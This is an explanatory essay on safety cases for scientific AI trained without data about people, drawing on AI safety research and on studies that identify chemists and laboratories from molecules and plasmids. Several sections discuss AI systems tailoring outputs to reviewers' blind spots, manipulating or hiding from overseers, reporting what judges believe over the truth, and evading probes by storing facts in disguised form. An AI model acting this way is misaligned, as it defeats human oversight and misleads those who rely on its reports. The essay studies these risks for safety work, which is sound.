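# Encoded knowledge of researchers and the safety case for human-free scientific AI

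## What would a safety case for a scientific AI that knows nothing of people claim?

Developers train a human-free scientific AI for scientific work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or designing molecules, on data chosen to teach it as little as possible about people. The idea comes from AI safety research, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. The safety argument is that a system with no information about what people believe or want should find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. But people make scientific data. Chemists decide which molecules to synthesise, pathologists stain the tissue slides, and laboratories keep the same habits for years, so a system may learn something about the people behind the data even where no name appears. Whether this undermines the safety argument depends on how much the system learns and on exactly what the argument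 claims.

Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward the general idea in 2019, when they asked safety researchers to work harder on designs without human models. A human model is anything in a system that lets it predict what people believe, approve of or do. Their example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The following year, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) included STEM AI, a design that developers would train only on science and mathematics to keep it from modelling humans.

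Kumar and Garrabrant also noted that even a task as abstract as solving puzzles contains information about whoever designed the puzzles, and they listed such "implicit human models" among the difficulties of their own proposal. Their advice was still nearly all-or-nothing, to model humans very well or not at all, but real training data don't allow such a clear choice.

### Three degrees of human-free

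The strictest version is a model of non-text data. A protein model takes in sequences of amino acids and the positions of atoms, a chemistry model takes in atoms and the bonds between them, and a pathology model takes in images of stained tissue. Nothing in such data states a belief or a wish. What people leave behind is indirect: the choice of what to measure, the instrument, the stain. (A model of human tissue does learn a good deal about human beings, but about their bodies, and a model of tumours predicts nobody's opinions.)

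A looser version is a model trained only on scientific literature. It can take questions and answer them in English, which makes it far more useful, but every paper in its training data was written by people to convince other people. Papers contain author lists, citations, acknowledgements and disputes with rival groups, and some fields, such as psychology and economics, study human behaviour. A developer could leave those fields out, but the training data would still include thousands of chemists defending their results against the objections they expected from reviewers.

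The loosest case is a general model with the material about people taken out. The developer starts with a large, mixed collection of text and filters out biographies, fiction, personal messages and anything else that appears to teach human behaviour. Software manuals and engineering forums may well pass through the filter, even though their writers were trying to anticipate readers' mistakes. The developer can therefore honestly claim only that most of the material about people is gone, whereas the developer of a protein model can make a claim about the kind of data used.

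A comparison in Kumar and Garrabrant's post supports this ordering. They judged an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world significantly less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. But stricter versions tend to be less useful. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well. A network that accepts only molecules cannot even take an instruction. Developers will therefore be continually tempted to move from the strict version to the looser ones.

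### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A developer who wants others to accept that such a system is safe has to explain why, and other industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The practice began formally in the United Kingdom and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

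A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept, for example that a chemistry model cannot manipulate the chemists who review its proposals. The evidence is what the developer can produce, such as an inventory of the training files and a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is usually the part most likely to fail. Even if the inventory contains no names, somebody still has to explain why a system trained on those files could not manipulate anyone.

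A defeater is something that, if true, would make a step of the case fail. One defeater for the case just described would be that the training files include ten years of the reviewers' correspondence. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining such cases, includes a negative view of the argument alongside the positive one, so the people writing a case must look for defeaters themselves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on that method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.

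The standard sorting of safety arguments for AI comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates it with a robber and a diamond. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). An inability argument holds that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried and nobody restrained it.

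Clymer and colleagues gave inability arguments a fixed pattern. A red team, made up of testers who play the attacker, lists the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system able to cause the harm in those ways could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on demonstrations of how to do them. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is inventive enough compared with real adversaries.

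Clymer and colleagues judge that tests of this kind can supply strong evidence but scale weakly, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise forecast that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones would rely on them less as capabilities grew. A human-free scientific AI is an attempt to escape that forecast in one respect. The idea is that its ability in chemistry may improve without limit while its ability to handle people stays the same, because nothing in its training concerns them.

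The use of safety cases in 2026 still lags behind the theory. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Barrett and colleagues found that customers who build on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but developers do not currently make these available.

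For manipulation in particular, there are two ways to argue inability. According to Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, a developer can show that the model consistently fails tests of manipulation, or that it lacks one of the abilities that manipulation requires. They name situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind, the last being the ability to represent what others believe and want. The case for a human-free scientific AI takes the second way and bets on theory of mind. Written out in full, it would run roughly like this:

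1. The training data exclude people: they contain nothing about what people think, want or do.
2. The system learns about people only from its training data, and nobody teaches it more once it is in use.
3. The trained system therefore contains no human model.
4. Without a human model, the system cannot predict what its overseers believe, what they will approve or which errors they will miss.
5. A system that cannot predict these things cannot choose its outputs for their effect on the overseers.
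6. The system therefore cannot manipulate its overseers, even if it tried.

Encoded knowledge of researchers casts doubt on step 3. Step 1 is false on a strict reading because the data contain traces of authors and laboratories, but a developer can accept this as long as the trained system learns nothing that matters from them. If it does learn something that matters, step 3 no longer follows, and steps 4 to 6 lose their support. The dispute is over whether such knowledge matters, since a record of which laboratory made a molecule is information about people but looks very little like a theory of mind.

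Barrett and colleagues want safety cases to list and defend each "felicitous falsehood", meaning an idealisation or simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the decision at hand. The claim that "the training data exclude people" is an obvious candidate.

Step 2 has problems too. Clymer and colleagues imagined a system that could not develop biological weapons until hundreds of conversations with biology professors supplied the missing steps. A chemistry model that keeps learning from its exchanges with chemists could learn about chemists in the same way. Clymer and colleagues' fine-tuning test also does not fit this case well. Training a human-free system on demonstrations of persuasion teaches it what its developers left out, so if it then succeeds, the tester has to work out whether it already had the ability.

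### A chemistry model and three thresholds

Suppose developers train a neural network to predict how strongly molecules bind to a protein, using a large collection of molecules with measured binding strengths. Chemists at 64 laboratories made the molecules, in equal numbers. The training files contain no names, but laboratories have their own styles. One has built on the same ring of atoms for a decade, and another prefers reactions its students already know. The network may therefore have learned to identify which laboratory made a molecule. Researchers have looked for this effect in real chemical data.

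A source variable is a label that identifies who produced a piece of data, such as its author, laboratory or institution. Here it is the laboratory's name, which the developers keep in a separate file and never give to the network.

To find out whether the network has learned that label anyway, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activations. The activations are the list of numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer; call the list *h*. For each laboratory *k* the probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, and it computes a score:

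*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

The probe's answer is the laboratory with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, not the network. Suppose the probe receives the activations for a molecule outside its training data. If Laboratory 12 made the molecule and gets the highest score, the probe has read the source variable correctly.

Mutual information puts a number on how much there is to read. It is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

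*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the initial uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. With 64 equally likely laboratories, the initial uncertainty is 6 bits. If the activations always narrow these to four equally likely laboratories, 2 bits remain, so the activations carry 4 bits of information about the source.

Kumar and Garrabrant also used mutual information, but between a system's outputs and the auditor, the person or procedure that judges those outputs before anyone acts on them. Measuring how much information there is about who made a molecule does not show how much there is about how a reviewer will judge a proposal, even if both amounts are four bits.

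"The network knows about the laboratories" can mean at least three things, and each is a possible threshold at which the safety case fails.

The first threshold is decodability, which means that a probe recovers the source variable from the activations better than proper baselines do. Blind guessing would identify the right laboratory once in 64 attempts. In the four-laboratory case above, the best possible decoder of the activations would be right once in four attempts, and a linear probe might be right once in five. The probe must also beat a classifier given only each molecule's weight and number of rings, because that classifier may do better than blind guessing too.

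The second threshold, behavioural use, requires that changing the encoded source variable change the model's outputs. An experimenter would feed in a molecule from Laboratory 12, alter the activations so that they indicate Laboratory 40, and leave everything else about the molecule unchanged. If Laboratory 12 publishes mostly its successes and the predicted binding falls after the switch, the network had predicted stronger binding partly because of where the molecule came from.

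The third is person-level capability, which means the model can predict or change what a particular person thinks or does. Suppose the head of Laboratory 12 reviews proposals from a larger system built around the network. The system would reach this threshold if it could predict that she rejects any synthesis that needs a palladium catalyst, or if it could arrange its proposals so that she approves a bad one. The same would be true if the reviewer had made none of the molecules in the training data.

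## Which dangers is ignorance of people meant to remove?

A network that can tell Laboratory 12's molecules from Laboratory 40's encodes information about people, and how much that matters depends on what could go wrong. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes six dangers: people could find it harder to check the system's work; the system could manipulate them; it could pursue a distorted version of their values; outsiders could exploit those values by making threats; the system could create simulated minds that suffer; and it could produce subsystems with aims of their own. These dangers require very different knowledge. To tailor a bad design to its reviewers' blind spots, a system needs information about what they overlook, but a simulated mind could suffer without resembling any reviewer.

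### Audits and manipulation

The argument about audits starts with the example of a city that needs a mass transit system. Developers want a highly capable AI to design it, but they aren't sure they have made the AI safe. They run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then about stranger invented cities to test how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must now decide whether to give the AI the real city's data and build the resulting design.

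Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI system's transit designs more readily if the system had no human model. Reviewers can only judge how good a design looks, and it may look good because it is good or because it suits their tastes and blind spots. A system with data on transit but none on reviewers cannot tailor designs to those blind spots, so the reviewers' approval is better evidence that a design is good.

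Some invented numbers show how much better. Suppose half of a system's designs are good and the reviewers approve nine in ten of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they also approve one in ten of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose the system knows what the reviewers overlook and gets eight in ten of its bad designs approved:

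(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The chance was 0.5 before the review, so the developers now learn almost nothing from an approval, even though the reviewers treat good designs exactly as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student knows.

The harmful knowledge here is what the auditor approves of and what the auditor misses. General knowledge about people, such as that tired readers skip appendices, would supply part of it. The system doesn't need to know anyone's name, and it may not need a theory of mind. Suppose the developers of the chemistry network reward it for proposals that chemists accept, and chemists from Laboratory 12 do the reviewing. The network could win more approvals by building on those chemists' favourite ring of atoms.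 So the second threshold, behavioural use, may already be enough to cause trouble for audits.

Ignorance of people doesn't remove this danger entirely. If the reviewers find a flaw, the developers will reject the design, change the system and try again. After enough rounds, the version that survives may be one whose flaws the reviewers cannot see, even if no version knew anything about the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, because rounds of debugging happen far less often than steps of the system's own search.

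Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted in 2021 that audits deserve this much weight. He thought getting the design right in the first place does far more for safety. He also pointed out that an audit checks whether the work agrees with what people want, so a system that passes must already have some information about that. That is true, but the information can be fairly harmless. A transit system designer has to know that passengers dislike waiting, but can know this without knowing which pages of the report the planning committee will skip.

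The worry about manipulation also covers things that nobody planned to audit. Kumar and Garrabrant's examples are breaking into supposedly secure computers, hiding intentions and activity from the people in charge, and manipulating those people. A good psychological model makes all of these much easier because it helps the system predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its actions. General psychology would help a lot, but person-level capability matters most here because hiding from a particular overseer also requires knowing what that overseer checks. Of the arguments, this is the only one Shah accepted without reservation.

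Kumar and Garrabrant add that modelling people and manipulating them are close together "in design space". A programming error or a confused idea can lead developers to build a different system from the one they planned, so they want every system close to the planned one to be safe as well. A system that predicts people accurately is close to a dangerous one that uses the same predictions to steer them.

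For audits, Kumar and Garrabrant consider the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditor. For errors in building the system, they consider the mutual information between its knowledge and human preferences. The difference matters for encoded knowledge of researchers because a network may store which laboratory made a molecule without that information affecting any of its predictions. Less mutual information is better on either measure, but Kumar and Garrabrant never say how much would be too much. They could hardly require zero, since they admit that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people behind them.

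### Values, threats and simulated minds

Wrongly encoded values are a danger if developers intend a limited task but mistakenly build a system that pursues an objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would then prefer an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles. In their toy example, the sign of the objective is reversed. A system that has learned in detail what makes human lives go well, and then maximises the opposite, would produce a much worse outcome than one that tries to solve as few puzzles as possible.

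The system would need to know what people in general care about, and that knowledge would have to be part of its objective. Knowing the habits of 64 laboratories would add almost nothing to it. A reversed sign can still be harmful in a system that knows nothing about human minds. If the sign were reversed in a chemistry model that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it, the model could look for poisons using only knowledge of bodies. Shah objected instead that it was not at all compelling to imagine developers building a general-purpose optimiser and inserting a description of human values that they could never correct.

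One danger is that other people will use threats to influence the system. If a system knows what its owners value and cares about satisfying those values, a third party can gain something by threatening to violate them. Knowledge of the owners' values isn't enough by itself, because such threats wouldn't influence a system that doesn't care what happens to the owners. Shah concluded that this argument conflicts with the aim of safety research, because a system that cares about what its owners value can be threatened, but he would much rather have that system than one that doesn't care. One reply to him was that a well-meaning system might still handle threats badly, so it would help to limit the damage a single failure can do. Shah would say that a system that gave in to such threats without consulting anyone had failed to do what its owners want.

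"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes a person matter morally, including the capacity to suffer. Such a model would have to reproduce much of how a mind works, though it would not have to represent anyone in particular. A record of who prefers which reaction falls far short of that. Shah expected the problem to be temporary if people succeed in making AI safe, since they would presumably stop it fairly quickly.

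The last danger is that a system trained to predict people ends up containing something that acts like one. People choose actions for their consequences, so to predict them a system may have to search through possible predictors, some of which also choose actions for their consequences. One of these could have aims the developers never intended. Here too, the relevant knowledge is about how people in general pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think human modelling raises this risk only slightly, and Shah wasn't convinced that it necessarily raises it at all.

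Encoded knowledge of authors and laboratories is therefore relevant mainly to audits and manipulation. The other four dangers would require the system to have either a broad grasp of human values or something close to a working model of a mind. A chemistry network could identify every laboratory in its data without having either.

### STEM AI and the price of ignorance

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proposed STEM AI in 2020. The proposal has two parts. Developers would restrict the training data to science, engineering and mathematics, and they would use transparency tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a network, to make sure that the system isn't reasoning about other subjects.

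Hubinger expected that a system ignorant of people would be unable to trick them "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour. This is a claim about degree, so it is weaker than the inability argument that a safety case would need. Hubinger also expected it to be easier to keep such a system from becoming an agent with its own goals, because modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become one.

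Hubinger did not think ignorance would be enough. At very high levels of capability, the best solver of scientific problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Restricting the system to science doesn't fully prevent this, because a system that reasons only about science could still build another that reasons about everything else. He proposed either preventing the network from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensuring that any such search considers only the immediate step.

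Hubinger thinks protein folding and nanotechnology could be valuable enough to justify building a STEM AI. But such an AI would not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might even make things worse by speeding up technology, including AI development, without matching progress in safety.

Shah had already argued in 2019, in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, that avoiding human models necessarily costs a great deal of performance. He pictured all the ways a system could behave and asked how much information it takes to select the behaviour that people want. Each bit halves the number of candidates:

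candidates left = *N* / 2ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of possible behaviours and *b* is the number of bits the system has received and correctly understood. Twenty bits narrow a million possible behaviours down to about one. The most useful systems will be those that get the most bits about what people want, and a system with enough of those bits understands people very well, whether or not anybody meant to give it a human model. A system can stay ignorant of people only by working with fewer bits, which limits its usefulness.

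This argument is strong against a human-free personal assistant but much weaker against a human-free binding predictor. The information needed to select a good binding prediction comes from measurements of molecules, and little of it concerns what anyone wants. The ceiling returns when the goal is a drug rather than a binding prediction, because the system then has to know which side effects patients will tolerate and what a hospital will pay. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded a related point, that developers may want to reproduce some aspects of human thinking to improve performance and find that they have reproduced human preferences too.

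In his comment, Shah also asked who could accept lower performance. He thought that either very strong global coordination could keep everyone away from systems with human models, or a single developer could be so far ahead that its less useful system would still be decisive. He considered the second particularly unlikely, because the leading developer's system would have to help reshape the world without being able to consider how society would respond. Garrabrant has never claimed to have a good plan. In 2021 he offered one that he called unrealistic, in which a scientific AI works out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and people then use the computer to run a safe procedure that requires too much computation to run today.

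### Telling modelling from manipulation

Garrabrant had changed his main reason by February 2021, when he and Shah recorded a conversation about their disagreement. He said the 2019 post had left out what he now considered the strongest argument. Suppose overseers can look inside a system and want to stop it from manipulating them. If the system is supposed to think about people for legitimate reasons, they must distinguish acceptable thoughts about people from unacceptable ones. Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that with a system much more intelligent than its overseers. Distinguishing thoughts about physics from thoughts about people looked more feasible to him, perhaps after twenty years of hard work. He would therefore forbid all thinking about people, because overseers would have a better chance of enforcing that rule.

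On this argument, even harmless traces of researchers are a problem. If every chemistry network encodes something about laboratories, an alarm that responds to any sign of people will go off for every chemistry network. The overseers would then have to decide which signs to ignore, a decision the rule was meant to spare them. That decision would be easier if encoded laboratory habits looked clearly different, inside the network, from a representation of what somebody believes.

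Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He proposed rating how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of treating human modelling as a yes-or-no matter. He claimed that a system's rating depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. He had in mind methods such as iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants, a new model learns from the result, and the cycle repeats. People are involved throughout, but Shah expected a model trained only on physics questions to learn mostly physics.

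Garrabrant replied that the people in such a scheme supply answers about physics and also oversee how the model reaches its answers, and that their judgements of good and bad reasoning reveal a lot about them. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, but feedback on process probably cannot be. Shah guessed that feedback on process might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics system, though he immediately said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, he put the increase at around 1 per cent.

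These invented figures are compatible with his original claim. Suppose the physics task alone gives a system 1 unit of information about people and the marketing task gives 1,000. Feedback on process raises the totals to 10 and 1,010, so the task still accounts for most of the difference between the systems. But a developer whose safety case rests on the physics system having almost no model of humans cannot ignore a tenfold increase. Two chemistry models trained on identical files could also differ in how much they learn about people, if one is rewarded according to measured binding strengths and the other according to chemists' grades for each step of its reasoning. An inventory of the training files would not reveal that difference.

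Giving up feedback on process creates a different risk. Training then has to discover a way of reasoning by itself, much as evolution did, and the result may be so alien that nobody understands how it works. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is greater, but he wanted researchers to study both because they differ in kind. Shah thought that a scientific AI without human models would be the safer choice while systems are only somewhat more intelligent than people. He was far more afraid of it for systems of unlimited intelligence, because a system that seeks resources would benefit from studying the outside world, including people, and could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

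In the discussion that followed, a listener asked how anyone could build such a system, when the usual method is to train networks on large amounts of human data. Garrabrant pointed to programs that learn Go by playing against themselves and suggested that something similar might work for mathematics or for physics in a simulated environment. Shah had earlier cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as proof that superhuman scientific work is sometimes possible without modeling humans, but he would probably bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general that way.

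Another participant, Donald Hobson, warned that people reveal things about themselves through side channels, even when they only solve equations. Garrabrant conceded that these leaks exist in theory and would be worrying in the limit, but he hoped that a system could do something great before they became a problem.

Someone else asked about reasoning that concerns agents in general rather than humans in particular. A system that understood agency might attack whoever was running it without learning that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents frightening, though less so than reasoning about people, and he didn't know whether a very powerful system could do without it. Shah said that anyone who tries this approach should probably rule out general reasoning about agents as well. A safety case based only on ignorance of people would not cover this danger.

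Hobson also objected that mutual information is too low a bar for saying that a system models people. Good transit designs and competent reviewers' verdicts share information even if the designer has never heard of a reviewer, because both depend on which designs move passengers quickly. Hobson suggested counting only what remains once physics and other background facts are known:

*I*(outputs; judgement | background facts)

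Garrabrant answered that he had never meant mutual information as the actual test. He suspected that the right concept, which he called "logical mutual information", does not exist yet. His closest example came from research on fair credit scoring, where developers check whether they can read an applicant's race from a network's last layer and then train the network until they can't. He wanted a much better version of this method, applied to thinking about humans instead of race.

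### Answering honestly or predicting the judge

In June 2021 Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, analysed a failure that doesn't require the system to want anything from its overseers. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that human judges consider correct. The model could learn to answer honestly or to predict what a human would say, and both earn the same reward as long as the judges are right. But suppose the data show that a catalyst breaks down after a week, while the judges, who tested it for a day, believe it is stable. They would then reward a model that predicts their view and answers that the catalyst is stable, rather than one that honestly answers that it breaks down.

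Christiano asked whether hiding information about people would push training towards honesty. A model that already contains a good model of people can reuse it to answer questions, which may be easier to learn than answering honestly. That shortcut would not exist if the model had no information about people. But he considered some leakage inevitable in practice, because anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training might then produce a model somewhere between one that answers honestly and one that predicts its judges. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but said it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

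Hiding information about people does not prevent a model from reaching the same bad result another way. To answer questions, a model has to translate its own representation of the world into the terms its judges use. It could learn to work out what the judges would conclude from what they can observe, and report that conclusion instead of the truth. The training questions and their approved answers already contain enough information to learn this. A developer who wants a scientific system that answers in English therefore cannot prevent it from learning how its judges see the world, even if the scientific data contain no information about people. A network that takes in molecules and outputs binding strengths avoids this problem because it does not answer questions.

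Christiano's deeper worry was about security through obscurity, which works only until the other side discovers some hidden fact. The facts about people that developers hide stay the same from year to year, while AI systems become more sophisticated. He noted that in cryptography, hiding a secret key is different from hiding how the whole protocol works. He preferred methods that would keep a model honest even if it understood both people and its own training very well, and he would return to hiding information only if the alternatives failed.

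The worry applies to traces of researchers in scientific data. A more capable network may extract more from the same traces, so a test that finds little knowledge of researchers in this year's network is weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same files next year. How much this matters depends on whether the system has any reason to use that knowledge, since a system with no stake in how its judges react might be safe even if nothing about them were hidden from it.

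Checking that a network hasn't learned the hidden facts is also difficult. One method is to train a second network, an adversary, to extract those facts from the first one's internal states, and to train the first so that the adversary fails. The discussion of Christiano's post brought out a flaw in this method. It works only if the adversary hasn't already learned the facts, and general facts about people are the same in every training run. An adversary that learns to answer questions about people may therefore have memorized the answers instead of extracting them from the first network. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power creates a different weakness, because the first network may then be able to store the facts in a disguised form.

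Source variables such as the laboratory are easier to test, because the laboratory varies between molecules and a tester can withhold some of the labels from the adversary. This does not provide a comparable test of whether the network understands people.

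## How much do scientific data reveal about who produced them?

ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins, is a real counterpart to the invented collection of molecules from 64 laboratories. Curators extract most of its data from published papers. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, December 2025) tested whether a model could tell who had made a molecule from its structure alone. Blevins and Quigley got the idea from a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognised the style of the well-known chemist Stuart Schreiber. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. Blevins and Quigley suspected that models which appear to have learned chemistry may similarly be relying on cues about which chemist made a molecule.

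### Naming the chemist

Researchers matched the molecules in ChEMBL to the authors who reported them. They kept only authors with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules, which left 1,815. They represented each molecule as a fingerprint, a string of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains. They then trained a classifier built from many small decision trees to estimate, from a molecule's fingerprint, the probability that each author had reported it.

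A classifier could do well at this just by recognising near-copies of molecules from its training data. Blevins and Quigley therefore split the data by scaffold, the framework of rings and connecting atoms left when the side groups are removed. They put all molecules with the same scaffold in the same part of the data, so no test molecule shared a scaffold with a training molecule.

The classifier ranked the right author first for 27 per cent of the test molecules, in the top five for 60 per cent and in the top ten for 68 per cent. A dummy model that used only how often each author appears scored 0.03, 0.15 and 0.33 per cent on the same measures. Some chemists were much easier to recognise than others. Carrie Haskell-Luevano makes large ring-shaped molecules from unusual amino acids, and the classifier ranked her first for 75.5 per cent of her test molecules. When Blevins and Quigley trained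 a separate classifier for each author, some of the classifiers did little better than chance.

An author's name is only a rough proxy for a laboratory. A paper may list biologists who made none of the molecules, and a prediction counted as correct if it named anyone on the list. The labels consist of a surname and initials, so two chemists called W. Liu would count as one person. Splitting the data by scaffold can also leave slightly different scaffolds from the same project in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may partly be recognising projects instead of personal habits. In either case the structures carry information about their source, so even purely molecular data are not strictly human-free.

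### Predicting activity from the chemist

In the second stage, Blevins and Quigley asked whether knowing the chemist is enough to predict what a molecule does. They trained another model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein, meaning that a concentration of one micromolar or less produces the measured effect. The model received a code for the protein and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first stage, but no fingerprint.

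A research group may spend ten years on one receptor and publish mostly molecules that act on it. A model that recognises the group's style could then predict "active" for that receptor without having learned why the molecules bind.

The main score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Average precision instead rewards a model for putting active examples at the top of its list, and guessing scores about 0.25 because about a quarter of the examples are active. These are averages over five random splits of the data:

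| What the model received | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author model and the fingerprint model have about the same AUROC. They differ by 0.004, while each varied by more than 0.06 from split to split. But the fingerprint model's AUROC of 0.656 is weak for a model that uses the structure, so the author model has only matched a low standard.

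The set-up may also overstate the author model's performance. Blevins and Quigley trained the author classifier once, then drew new random splits for the second stage. Some of the molecules used to test the second model may therefore have been used to train the first, which would make their author probabilities more accurate than those for a new molecule. It is also unclear how much the protein code contributes by itself. Some proteins probably have many more active molecules in the data than others, so a model could do better than chance from the protein code alone. The molecular-weight baseline might have settled this, but Blevins and Quigley describe it inconsistently, once with the protein code and once without.

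The bigger problem is that the author probabilities contain a lot of information about the molecule's structure. Blevins and Quigley trained simple linear classifiers to reconstruct individual digits of a molecule's fingerprint from its author probabilities, with a median AUROC of about 0.9. Suppose a molecule gets a probability of 0.3 for a chemist who builds on coumarins and 0.2 for one who attaches unusual sugars. The molecule probably contains something like a coumarin or a sugar, and the second model can use that fact without relying on anything about the two chemists.

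Structure and authorship are so closely linked in this part of ChEMBL that a good score isn't enough to tell which one a model relied on. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary activity models use information about chemists. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on authors absent from the training data, though they don't report such a test. They also recommend comparing models with baselines that receive only the source. Another useful baseline would receive the actual author's name instead of 1,815 probabilities, since a name contains much less chemical information.

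They also did not probe a trained scientific model. They trained their first classifier on molecules labeled with authors' names, and its only task was to predict those names. Its success means the molecules contain this information, but a network trained only to predict binding might discard it.

### Counting the bits

The author classifier provides a real example of the calculation with 64 laboratories. Singling out one of 1,815 equally likely authors takes

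log₂ 1,815 ≈ 10.8 bits

Blevins and Quigley report a log-loss of 3.66 for the classifier. Log-loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the right author. They don't name the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly the natural one. A uniform guess would then score ln 1,815 ≈ 7.50, and their dummy model scored 7.53. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits:

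3.66 / 0.693 ≈ 5.3 bits

10.8 − 5.3 ≈ 5.5 bits

The classifier therefore saves about 5.5 of the 10.8 bits. The uncertainty that remains is equivalent to an even choice among about 39 authors.

This is only an estimate of the mutual information between structure and author. A better classifier might reduce the uncertainty further, though some of it may be impossible to remove, because a molecule with three prolific authors has three right answers. If a few authors made a large share of the molecules, the initial uncertainty was less than 10.8 bits, and the real reduction is smaller.

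These bits measure how far a molecule's structure narrows down a list of names, not power over anyone. If Blevins and Quigley had included twice as many authors, singling one out would have taken another bit, but the classifier would have contained no more information about what any of them thinks. Even if it identified Haskell-Luevano as a molecule's maker with certainty, which is worth the full 10.8 bits, it could not predict whether she would approve a proposal, because nothing in its training connects her name to her opinions.

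Far fewer bits can be much more dangerous. If a reviewer approves half of the proposals she sees, each verdict carries one bit of information. A system that could predict every verdict would have just one bit per proposal, but it could use that bit to submit only those bad designs she would approve.

### Laboratories in engineered DNA

Engineered DNA identifies its makers even more clearly, and research on it uses laboratories as the labels. Most of the work concerns plasmids, small circular DNA molecules that genetic engineers use to carry genes into cells. An engineer decides which parts to include, in what order, and how to join them. Researchers want to trace these decisions back to a laboratory to credit useful designs and find the source of dangerous ones.

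*Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition in 2020 to identify which laboratory each plasmid came from. Teams received data on 81,833 plasmids from Addgene, a repository through which laboratories share them. The plasmids came from 3,751 laboratories, but the organisers pooled those with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, which left 1,314 categories. The winning team's first choice was right for 81.9 per cent of the test plasmids, and the right answer was among its first ten choices for 94.9 per cent. Combining the prize-winning models raised these figures to 83.1 and 95.1 per cent. The best earlier models had identified the right laboratory about three times in four.

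The third-placed team came close to the winner without a neural network and with less than an hour of ordinary computing. In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, Camargo, Soares and colleagues (2021) also tried BLAST, a standard tool that only searches for similar stretches of sequence. Its first ten answers included the right laboratory 76.9 per cent of the time. Much of the signature is probably reused DNA, because laboratories build new plasmids from pieces of their old ones, and recognising that DNA doesn't require knowing what the engineers were thinking.

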